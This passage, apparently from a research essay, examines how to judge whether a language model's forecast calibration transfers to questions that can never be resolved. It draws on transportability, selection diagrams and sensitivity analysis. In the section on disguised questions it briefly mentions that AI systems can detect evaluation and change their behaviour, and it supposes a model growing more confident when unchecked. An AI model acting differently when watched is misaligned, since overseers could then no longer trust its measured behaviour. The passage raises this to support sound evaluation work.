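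Inconsistency in individual cases does not prove miscalibration. Kato gives the example of a forecaster who always assigns 0% or 100% to a statement and is always right, but assigns 50% to its negation every time. If half the statements are true, both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though each pair adds up to 50% or 150%. Incoherence refutes this kind of calibration only if it remains after averaging, either over all cases or over cases that received the same forecast.

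Passing proves even less. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests a commercial model on questions with three possible labels, describes a system that assigns probability 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation. This system satisfies all the identities in the study but gives no information about any question. A simulator that reports what an evaluator would conclude also passes, as long as the evaluator's conclusions are consistent. Kato therefore reads a bound of zero as "not refuted".

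Coherence may still be a rough guide to forecast quality. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* applied ten logical checks to a range of forecasters built on language models. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores on questions that later resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but there was little correlation for others. Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent improved their results only on the checks used for the adjustment, and did not make them more accurate.

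In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found a similar disconnect in the other direction. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and common methods that improved calibration left these violations unchanged. The two results are compatible if more capable forecasters tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, but making a forecaster consistent adds no knowledge.

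*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested stock market forecasts and found more incoherence where the logical relations were richer, even in models that did well on simpler tasks. A negation test alone is therefore too easy. Coherence tests may be less informative than usual for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues want its training to work by removing inconsistencies. A predictor trained this way should pass many such tests whether or not its probabilities match the truth.

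### Disguising checkable questions

A minimal pair can test for the arrow from C (the cues that a question is checkable) to the forecast. The user asks the same question twice with the same evidence, but says in one version that an inquiry will score the forecast and in the other that nobody will. Both versions have the same true answer, so if the model's average forecast is 70% in one and 76% in the other, the two average errors must add up to at least 6 points.

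The wording needs care because some cues, such as a sealed archive, may be evidence about the answer. It is safer to vary whether anyone will score the forecast, since that has no bearing on what a minister knew years ago.

A minimal pair of unresolvable questions can show that a model's two forecasts disagree, but not which one is wrong. To find that out, the user can take questions with known answers, remove the deadlines and named data sources, and present them as matters that nobody will ever settle. In the earlier table, the model's 90% forecasts on uncheckable statements were right only 70% of the time. The user could not measure that error on questions that really were uncheckable, but can measure it on these disguised ones.

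Disguising questions also fixes the overlap problem with C, because the user sets C instead of waiting for questions that look uncheckable to appear in the source. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on forecasts.

In this experiment, a model might recognize a well-known benchmark question despite its new wording. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. The experiment also tests only C → F, because the disguised questions still come from the resolvable population, with that population's kind of evidence and proportion of true statements.

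Another test compares a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contains everything relevant that the model has inferred about the patient, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient has the condition. In four medical settings, the decisions did give further information, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

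That check requires knowing who was ill. A second check by Yamin and colleagues doesn't, so a user could apply it to unresolvable questions. As the model's stated probability of the condition rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the condition is present. Failure would show that the stated probabilities don't guide the model's decisions, but a model that acts consistently on a mistaken belief would pass.

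### Treating a resolvable population as the target

Users can also try the transfer on populations where outcomes exist. They set aside the answers for one resolvable population, predict its calibration curve from the other populations, and compare the prediction with the answers. A failed prediction refutes the claim that calibration carries over between populations in general, while success in populations with very different questions and evidence supports it.

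The number of populations tested limits how much support successful predictions can give the assumptions. Suppose the prediction succeeds in all ten populations. If it had a 26% chance of failing in each, ten successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out a failure rate of that size. Adding thousands of questions to each population wouldn't change this. The calculation also treats the target as a random draw from the same pool, but unresolvable questions are by definition never in that pool.

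The most relevant tests use questions that people expected to stay open. A sealed archive may open unexpectedly, or a mathematician may settle a conjecture that seemed out of reach. If a model recorded its probabilities beforehand, they can then be scored against the answers. But the questions that get resolved are a selected group. The conjectures that get settled may be those with short proofs or findable counterexamples, and a model could be well calibrated on them but not on the conjectures that remain open.

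### How often mechanisms have stayed the same

Researchers in social science and machine learning have carried out many rehearsals of this kind, with discouraging results. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies, testing 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they treated one as the source and the other as the target, and predicted the target's result from the source's data and the characteristics of the target's participants, such as age, gender, education and political ideology.

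If people with the same characteristics responded alike everywhere, 95% prediction intervals should have contained the target's result about 95% of the time. They contained it less often than that, and sometimes less often than intervals that made no adjustment. In a selection diagram, this means there was an arrow from S to the outcome, even though the laboratories had tried to follow the same procedure. Jin and colleagues also cite work on welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

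Their second finding is more encouraging. They divided the visible shift in participants' characteristics and the hidden shift in responses by the relevant standard deviations, and found that the hidden shift was usually no larger than the visible one. Intervals based on this assumption reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. The visible difference between populations can therefore indicate how large the hidden difference might be.

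Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences disturb the population in all directions. They don't expect the pattern to hold if, for example, one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. A fire that destroys some archives and spares others might fit their model, but officials destroying incriminating files does not, because the officials select cases by the answer. In the example where the evidence looked identical and only 40% of the claims given a 90% probability were true, the visible shift was zero and the hidden shift was large.

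In machine learning, the main results before 2025 concern tabular data on people and traffic. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), most of the loss came from a change in the relationship between the recorded features and the outcome, rather than in the features themselves. For example, when a model for predicting income moved from California to Puerto Rico, this kind of change accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy.

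They attribute this to relevant variables missing from the tables, such as local economic conditions. They expect fewer such changes in image and language tasks, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to answer. A question about a sealed archive is a language task, but its input lacks the decisive information, so in this respect it is more like the tables. A later version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found that algorithms designed to withstand such shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

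Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested the idea that causal relationships are more stable across populations than other relationships. For 16 prediction tasks, they chose features that almost certainly influence the outcome, such as education and past smoking for diabetes. If causal mechanisms carry over, models restricted to these features should lose less accuracy in new populations. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate in both the original and the new population. The restricted models' accuracy also did not drop less between the two populations.

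Nastl and Hardt stress that this doesn't contradict the theory, whose assumptions probably didn't hold in their data. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three of the data sets. The relationship with the outcome had changed most for many of the features labeled causal, while it was stable for many of those labeled non-causal. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes interfered. The causal model did perform better in a simulation where the non-causal features' relationship with the outcome reversed between training and testing.

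These studies measured treatment effects and accuracy, so they don't give a rate at which calibration fails. But they show that competent researchers, working with familiar variables, often misjudge which mechanisms two populations share. The researchers discovered these errors because the target's outcomes were available.

### Language models across subjects and levels of difficulty

Measurements of language models come closer to the case of a forecaster. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers, but underconfident on school science and reading comprehension, so no single correction would have worked for every set.

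One of the six sets separates difficulty from subject matter. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. The models were more confident about the 20-year range than the 1-year range, but the difference was too small. On average, they claimed 34.2% for the 1-year range, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

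If unresolvable questions are harder than those in the record, this pattern would make forecasts on them overconfident even when the record shows good calibration. The effect was much smaller in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their average calibration error on the life-expectancy questions was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, so newer models may show a smaller effect.

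Other recent studies fit a correction or a confidence threshold on one set of questions and try it on another:

| Study | Transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* | Between easier and harder mathematics problems | Corrections helped from easier to harder, but generally did harm in the other direction |
| *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* | From science questions to questions built around common misconceptions | Every model exceeded its 20% error budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 points |
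| *Future Confidence Distillation* | Between factual recall, logic and mathematics | Inconsistent, with no stable improvement |
| *CALIBER* | From mathematics to science and trivia | Calibration improved on two of three sets, with errors remaining |
| *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | From a varied collection of agent tasks to an unseen benchmark | Good calibration, close to that of training on the benchmark itself |

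The failures have different causes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds above which a model may answer. For one model, recalibration with answers from the new task reduced the excess errors from 12.6 points to 0.9, so its confidence had mostly been on the wrong scale. Another still had about 30 points of excess errors because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling can't fix.

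The asymmetry in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) favors transfer from easier problems to harder ones, which is the direction a user of unresolvable questions would need. But both sets consist of mathematics problems with answer keys, so the result is little evidence about transfer to questions of a different kind. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals of confidence inside a model carried over between data sets that call for similar reasoning, but not reliably between different kinds of reasoning.

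The positive results suggest that variety in the source helps. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, using only mathematics problems, and still improved calibration on two other subjects. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that transfer worked best between similar tasks, but its calibrator trained on many tasks also did well on a benchmark left out of its training. With a reduced set of features, that calibrator had a Brier score of 0.245 on the benchmark, compared with 0.233 for one trained on the benchmark itself.

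*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a result that looks worse than all of these but deserves less weight. A threshold fitted to one set of open-ended factual questions allowed no answers on another set, and the paper concludes that such tasks are incompatible for transfer. But thresholds fitted to the second set's own examples also allowed no answers, so moving between the sets can't be the whole explanation. Between two multiple-choice tests, a threshold fitted to one test let the model answer 28.8% of questions on the other, compared with 69.5% for a threshold fitted to the test it was used on.

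These studies vary the subject, format and difficulty of their questions, and calibration often changes with them. But all of the questions have known answers, so none of the studies can measure what happens to calibration when answers are unavailable. The disguised questions described above would be the closest substitute.

### The extrapolator's circle

To justify applying a finding to a target, researchers must know that the target resembles the source in the relevant ways. But if they knew the target that well, they might already know the answer and not need the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

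Steel replies that researchers can learn enough about the target without learning everything. In one of his examples, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice, and researchers want to know whether people are more like rats or mice. They can compare how the three species break the poison down, without waiting to see who gets cancer. They can also skip an early step in the process if any difference there would show up at a later step that they check.

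Donal Khosrowi (2019) doubts that this solves the problem in economics. In *Extrapolation of Causal Effects*, he argues that popular methods, such as adjusting for participants' characteristics, rest on demanding assumptions about the target. Supporting those assumptions may take so much knowledge of the target that researchers could work out the effect there directly. The results of Jin and colleagues lend his worry some support, since adjusting for the usual characteristics often wasn't enough.

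Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, imagine researchers who predict skin cancer from its causes and symptoms. The researchers know that one symptom looks different in the target population, but they aren't sure about another. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the doubtful symptom. The paper shows mathematically that a few target patients with known diagnoses can settle which model is better, if their errors differ enough.

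For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the difference must be at least of the order of

log(M) / n

where M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of target cases with known outcomes. Below that level, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. With many cases, even a small difference is enough. As n shrinks, the required difference grows, and at n = 0 no difference is large enough. Researchers who already know which mechanisms are shared need no target outcomes, but those who are unsure can't use outcomes to decide.

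Steel's shortcut also works less well here than in biology. For a hidden fact, the evidence comes after the truth, so checking the evidence should reveal a change in how often statements are true. But the evidence can also change for other reasons, and the two changes can cancel out, as in the example with 500 statements at 90%. For a future event, the answer is the last step in the chain, so only the event's consequences could reveal a change.

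The reply succeeds when the user knows why the answer is missing. Suppose a law closes all cabinet papers for 50 years, whatever they contain. The user can establish that without knowing what any minister knew, so the reasoning isn't circular. The law applies equally to guilty and innocent ministers, which supports leaving out any arrow from the answer to whether someone records it. Papers from earlier decades, already opened under the same law, provide a comparison. The user still has to argue that ministers and record-keeping haven't changed too much since then.

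If officials chose which papers to destroy, knowing their reasons would require knowing roughly what the papers said, which is the information that was lost. When the question is whether a recession would have happened if a bank had survived, there is no missing record to explain. Economists may know a good deal about how bank failures spread, and that knowledge can make one forecast more plausible than another, but no population has outcomes to check the forecasts against.

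## What can still be concluded when an invariance assumption is in doubt?

A user who can't check whether two populations share a mechanism can still work out how much the answer would change if the mechanisms differed. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. They represent the size of the difference as a number, repeat the calculation for a range of values, and report all the results.

In the example of the 80% forecasts, reweighting by question type gave 67.5% for the unresolvable questions, provided that statements of the same type and forecast were true equally often in both populations. To relax that condition, let δ be the difference in the log-odds of truth:

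log-odds of truth in the target = log-odds of truth in the source + δ

Both sides refer to statements of the same type with the same forecast. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ. At δ = −1, the odds shrink by a factor of about 2.7. With one quarter of the target questions in type a and three quarters in type b, the results are:

| δ | True in type a | True in type b | True among all 80% forecasts |
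|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 55% | 17% | 26% |
| −1 | 77% | 36% | 46% |
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 67.5% |
| +1 | 96% | 80% | 84% |
| +2 | 99% | 92% | 93% |

If the two types shift by different amounts, each with its own δ between −1 and +1, the overall share still lies between 46% and 84%, because it rises whenever either type's share rises.

Users often need to know only which side of a threshold the answer falls on. The 80% forecasts are more likely true than false unless their odds of being true fall below 4/9 of the source value (δ = −0.81). For the stated 80% to be right, those odds would have to nearly double.

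The same calculation can set a safety margin. Suppose a guardrail is calibrated on harms that people can recognize, and its developers want to block any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. If they think δ could be as high as +1 for harms that nobody would trace, they have to block actions that risk such harms whenever the forecast is above about 4%.

### Choosing a range for δ

*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) develops this method for estimating a model's error in a population without recorded outcomes. It uses an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each outcome y by e^(ηy) and rescales the results to add up to one. For a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's η is the δ used here.

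They also show that δ describes how cases end up in one population or the other. Among cases with the same features, e^δ is the odds of belonging to the target if the outcome is 1, divided by the odds if it is 0. In an earlier example, people recorded the answer for 60% of true statements and 20% of false ones. The odds of going unrecorded were 2 to 3 for a true statement and 4 to 1 for a false one. The ratio of these odds is 1/6, so δ = ln(1/6) ≈ −1.79. Someone who knows how a record came about may find it easier to judge this ratio than to guess how often unrecorded statements are true.

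To choose a range for δ, Steingrimsson and colleagues start from the overall frequency of the outcome in the target. In their example, the source is heart surgery patients who declined to join a randomized trial, and the target is those who joined. In the source, 18.6% died within ten years. Letting the target's death rate vary from half to double that figure gave δ a range of −0.95 to +1.25. Over that range, the model's estimated Brier score in the target went from 0.11 to 0.27.

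For most unresolvable questions, nobody knows the share of true statements, but it sometimes follows from logic. Suppose 200 unsigned memos each have exactly one author among five officials. Pairing every memo with every official gives 1,000 statements about authorship, of which exactly 200 are true, even if nobody ever learns which. A model that was calibrated on its track record gives 60% to 300 of these statements and 10% to the other 700, which implies 250 true ones. A δ of about −0.39 reduces the total to 200 by lowering the 60% to about 50% and the 10% to 7%. This correction assumes that δ is the same for both forecasts; otherwise, many other pairs of probabilities would also give 200.

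Where no such total exists, the user can compare statements of the same type and forecast across resolvable populations to see how far the odds shift. Some of the difference will be due to chance. If two populations each supply 100 statements and the true rate is 60% in both, their measured log-odds will differ by more than 0.3 about three times in ten. The user should allow for this noise before treating the largest observed gap as a real shift.

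A medical example gives a rough idea of how large δ might be. The COVID-19 model's prediction interval of 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted corresponds to a δ between about −1.6 and +0.7 for a patient with a predicted risk of 10%. With δ in that range, anywhere from 34% to 81% of the statements forecast at 80% would be true.

Shifts between resolvable populations may still be smaller than the shift to unresolvable ones. The invented cases from earlier sections show what various causes would amount to:

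| Cause of the difference | Share true in the source | Share true in the target | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that stay secret are more surprising | 60% | 40% | −0.81 |
| The model is more confident when nobody can check | 90% | 70% | −1.35 |
| Accusations replace written logs | 90% | 60% | −1.79 |
| More of the ministers knew about the fraud | 90% | 97.5% | +1.47 |

A range from −1 to +1 would miss three of the four shifts. These numbers don't measure how common such shifts are, but each comes from an ordinary scenario for how records are made, so a user needs a reason to rule out shifts of that size.

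*Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* applies the same model to treatment effects in a 2024 case study of political advertising, with a separate parameter for each treatment. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) has a separate parameter for each source population, which suits a user with several track records. Suppose a record of court cases implies that between 46% and 84% of the target statements are true, and a record from opened archives implies between 30% and 60%. If both ranges of δ are right, the true share lies between 46% and 60%. If the archives had implied between 20% and 40%, the two intervals would not overlap, and apart from sampling error, at least one range of δ would have to be too narrow. Comparing sources is one of the few ways to detect a mistaken range of δ without outcomes from the target.

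### Bounds from the diagram

Sensitivity analysis needs an assumed limit on how far a mechanism may shift. A selection diagram can sometimes narrow the answer without that limit, even when no transport formula exists. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call a quantity partially transportable if the diagram and the source data together bound its value in the target. The tightest bound is the most extreme value the quantity takes in any model that fits both the diagram and the data.

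The example of the ministers is small enough to work out by hand. Half the ministers in the source knew about the fraud, and the model gives 90% to 750 of 1,000 statements in the target. If S points only at the evidence, 500 of the target statements are true, which gives the upper limit of 67% from the earlier discussion. There is also a lower limit. Only 250 statements received the lower forecast, so at least 250 true ones must be among the 750 at 90%, which is 33%. Further assumptions narrow this range:

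| Assumption | Share true among the 90% forecasts |
|---|---|
| S may point at both the truth and the evidence | 0% to 100% |
| S points only at the evidence | 33% to 67% |
| In addition, ministers who knew are at least as likely to look guilty as those who didn't | 50% to 67% |
| In addition, 90% of those who knew look guilty, as in the source | 60% |

A narrow answer isn't necessarily better. Assuming that S points only at the truth gives exactly 97.5%, far outside the range in the second row.

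With more variables, a computer has to do the search. Infinitely many models fit a diagram, but when the variables have only a few possible values, a finite list covers everything the hidden causes can do. Suppose X affects Y and both are 0 or 1. Each case then belongs to one of four kinds: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. Combining these with the two values that X would take naturally gives eight groups, and a model amounts to a list of their proportions. The computer looks for the proportions that make the target quantity as large as possible, under two constraints:

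- each source model has to reproduce the data from its own population;
- where the diagram has no S arrow into a variable, the proportions that govern that variable have to be the same in source and target.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is tight, meaning no smaller limit would be valid for every model that fits. For images and other complicated data, they replace the equations with neural networks and use the same network for any mechanism that populations share.

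In one simulation, a classifier that used an unstable feature had an error rate of 1% in one source population and 4% in another, but 90% in the worst target population that the diagram allowed. A classifier that used only direct causes of the outcome had an error rate of 20% in every population. A third classifier used a consequence of the outcome whose mechanism was the same in all populations. Its worst error rate was about 5%, the lowest of the three.

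Their second experiment tests whether a classifier can tell if a handwritten digit is five or more. Each image is colored red or green, and the color agrees with the right answer in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allows this relationship to change in the target. In the worst target, ordinary training gave an error rate of about 95%, and a method that minimizes the error on the worst source gave 90%. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with a stable relationship to the answer, gave 65%, still worse than guessing. Jalaldoust and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on data from whichever target allowed by the diagram was worst for it. It learned to ignore color, and its error rate fell to about 25%, the lowest possible in this task.

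They note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their method used a diagram in which only the color could change. The 25% limit on error is also guaranteed only for targets that the diagram allows. If people in the target wrote their digits differently, the error could be higher.

Calibration at 80% is the share of target statements that are both true and forecast at 80%, divided by the share forecast at 80%. The user can count the second share, so only the first has to be bounded. Unlike a confidence interval, the resulting range doesn't shrink to a point as the track record grows, because it reflects what the diagram doesn't determine.

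Bounds can still be enough for a decision. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use them for an agent that learns by trial and error which action works best. The agent can skip any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result. In their 2026 revision, they guarantee the agent's performance only if the bounds from earlier data are valid.

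### Effect measures or diagrams?

The table for the ministers shows that a stronger assumption can turn a range into a single number. There is a long-running dispute about which assumptions are reasonable in medical trials, and Russian roulette became its standard example.

Huitfeldt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a treatment's effect can be the same in two populations. What they call homogeneity in distribution is the exchangeability condition that adjusting for pre-treatment characteristics relies on, with or without a diagram. Homogeneity in measure requires only that some comparison of the risks with and without treatment, such as their ratio, is the same in both populations. For example, codeine may cause side effects at different rates in Norway and Japan because some variants of a gene that affects how the body processes the drug are more common in one country than the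 other. If the risk ratio is the same among Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, researchers only have to adjust for the variant, even if other causes of the same symptoms differ greatly between the countries.

The difficulty is choosing the measure, since a constant ratio and a constant difference give different predictions whenever the baseline risks differ. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, argues that medicine could make significant advances by thinking harder about this choice. Huitfeldt's paper with colleagues bases the choice on two probabilities: that a person who would have the outcome without treatment still has it with treatment, and that a person who would avoid it without treatment still avoids it with treatment. These probabilities are the same in both populations if the biological factors behind a change of outcome are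 equally common in both and act in certain simple ways.

For a treatment that never prevents the outcome, the ratio of survival rates is then constant. In the Russian roulette trial this ratio is 5/6, and applying it to New York gives the 20.8% mortality expected with a six-chamber revolver. For a treatment that never causes the outcome, the risk ratio is constant instead.

Cinelli and Pearl got the same figure from a diagram and an equation for death, which together imply

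Y₁ ⊥ S | Y₀

where Y₁ and Y₀ are a person's outcomes with and without the game. Once we know whether someone would have died anyway, the city tells us nothing more about whether they would die if they played. Huitfeldt and colleagues use the same condition in different notation, so the two sides agree on the mathematics of this case. They disagree about where a researcher should start. Cinelli calls selection diagrams "indispensable" for thinking about effects that vary, while Huitfeldt and colleagues would usually start from an effect measure.

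Starting from the diagram can still give bounds when part of the assumption fails. Suppose the treatment could save some people, as a real medical treatment might. We could then no longer justify a constant survival ratio, but the condition above still implies that New York's mortality would be between 16.8% and 20.8%. The lower figure applies if the treatment saves everyone who would otherwise have died. Trials in two cities with different baseline risks would determine both probabilities exactly, and a third trial could test whether they are constant.

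In practice, though, as Huitfeldt and colleagues point out, a doctor may have good evidence that a drug's relative effect is stable without knowing enough about the disease to write an equation for it. They concede that few published models explain why an effect measure would stay constant, and that every approach has considerable limitations.

### Lung cancer screening

The choice between these assumptions can change the estimated benefit of a medical program by a factor of two. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (Robertson, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many deaths low-dose CT scans would prevent among Americans with a long history of smoking. The source was a trial in which 51,274 people received either CT scans or ordinary chest X-rays. The target was the national population eligible for such a trial, represented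 by 951 people from a health survey.

They transported the result in two ways. One carried over the risk of death itself in each arm of the trial, after adjusting for age, smoking history, existing illnesses and other characteristics. The other carried over only the risk ratio, with the same adjustments, and applied it to the death rate in the survey. After six years, the results were:

| | Deaths with CT scans | Deaths without CT scans | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
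|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 6.3% | 6.8% | −0.53 | 0.92 |
| Target, carrying over the distribution of outcomes | 8.0% | 8.7% | −0.62 | 0.92 |
| Target, carrying over the risk ratio | 13.7% | 15.0% | −1.23 | 0.92 |

That is about 62 deaths prevented per 10,000 people screened under one assumption and 123 under the other. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the data don't rule out that the two methods give the same difference.

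The survey can test one of the two assumptions, because hardly anyone in the country had access to CT screening at the time and the researchers know who died. Actual mortality without CT scans was 15.0%, well above the 8.7% estimate carried over from the trial. Robertson and colleagues argue that the use of X-rays in the trial can't explain the gap, since another large trial found that X-ray screening doesn't reduce mortality. In a selection diagram, S must therefore point at death even after all those adjustments. The gap is about +0.6 in log-odds, a real example of δ in a well-studied population.

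The survey doesn't test the other assumption, that the risk ratio is constant. The risk-ratio method matches the survey's 15.0% automatically because it uses that figure as an input, and nobody observed how CT scans would have affected the people surveyed. The case for a constant risk ratio depends on background knowledge about relative effects.

This method also can't be used on unresolvable questions, because it needs a baseline rate from the target. The nearest equivalent is the odds ratio between two forecasts. In the example where only the answer affected whether people recorded it, this ratio was the same inside and outside the record. As that example showed, we can use a stable ratio to learn which statements are more likely to be true, but not how likely they are.

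### Writing out a qualified claim

A defensible claim about unresolvable questions has to include its assumptions, since the track record alone doesn't determine the answer. Suppose that in the example of the 80% forecasts, the largest shift between any two resolvable populations, after allowing for noise, was 1. The user could then write:

> Between 46% and 84% of the unresolvable statements in this collection that the model forecasts at 80% are true, under three assumptions. First, the diagram is K → Y → E → F, with further arrows from K to E and F and from the checkability cues C to F, and S may point at K, Y, E and C but not at F. Second, among statements of the same type forecast at 80%, the log-odds of truth differ from those in the track record by δ, which lies between −1 and +1 because the largest shift found between resolvable populations was 1. Third, every type of question in the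 collection also occurs in the track record with a forecast of 80%.

The diagram in this claim is deliberately cautious. With S at both Y and E, the diagram alone would allow any answer from 0% to 100%, so the limits come entirely from the range of δ. The diagram still shows which differences δ has to cover. A user who could defend removing some of the arrows might get a narrower range from the diagram itself.

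The interval also leaves out sampling error. The record contains only 200 statements of type a and 100 of type b at this forecast, and adding the usual 95% margins widens the interval to about 39% to 89%.

If some questions have no counterpart in the record, the user can exclude them and say so, or count them first at 0% and then at 100%. If a tenth of the collection has no counterpart, the second option widens the original range of 46% to 84% to 41% to 86%. For treatment effects there is sometimes a third option. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2025) shows that researchers can keep their original target population despite a lack of overlap, as long as they match their weighted sample to it on every characteristic that changes the effect. For a calibration curve, the corresponding condition would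 be that the feature missing from the record has no bearing on how often such statements are true.

Readers who disagree with the claim can replace the part they doubt. For example, someone who suspects that officials destroyed files because of their contents might allow δ to go down to −2, which would reduce the lower limit from 46% to 26%.
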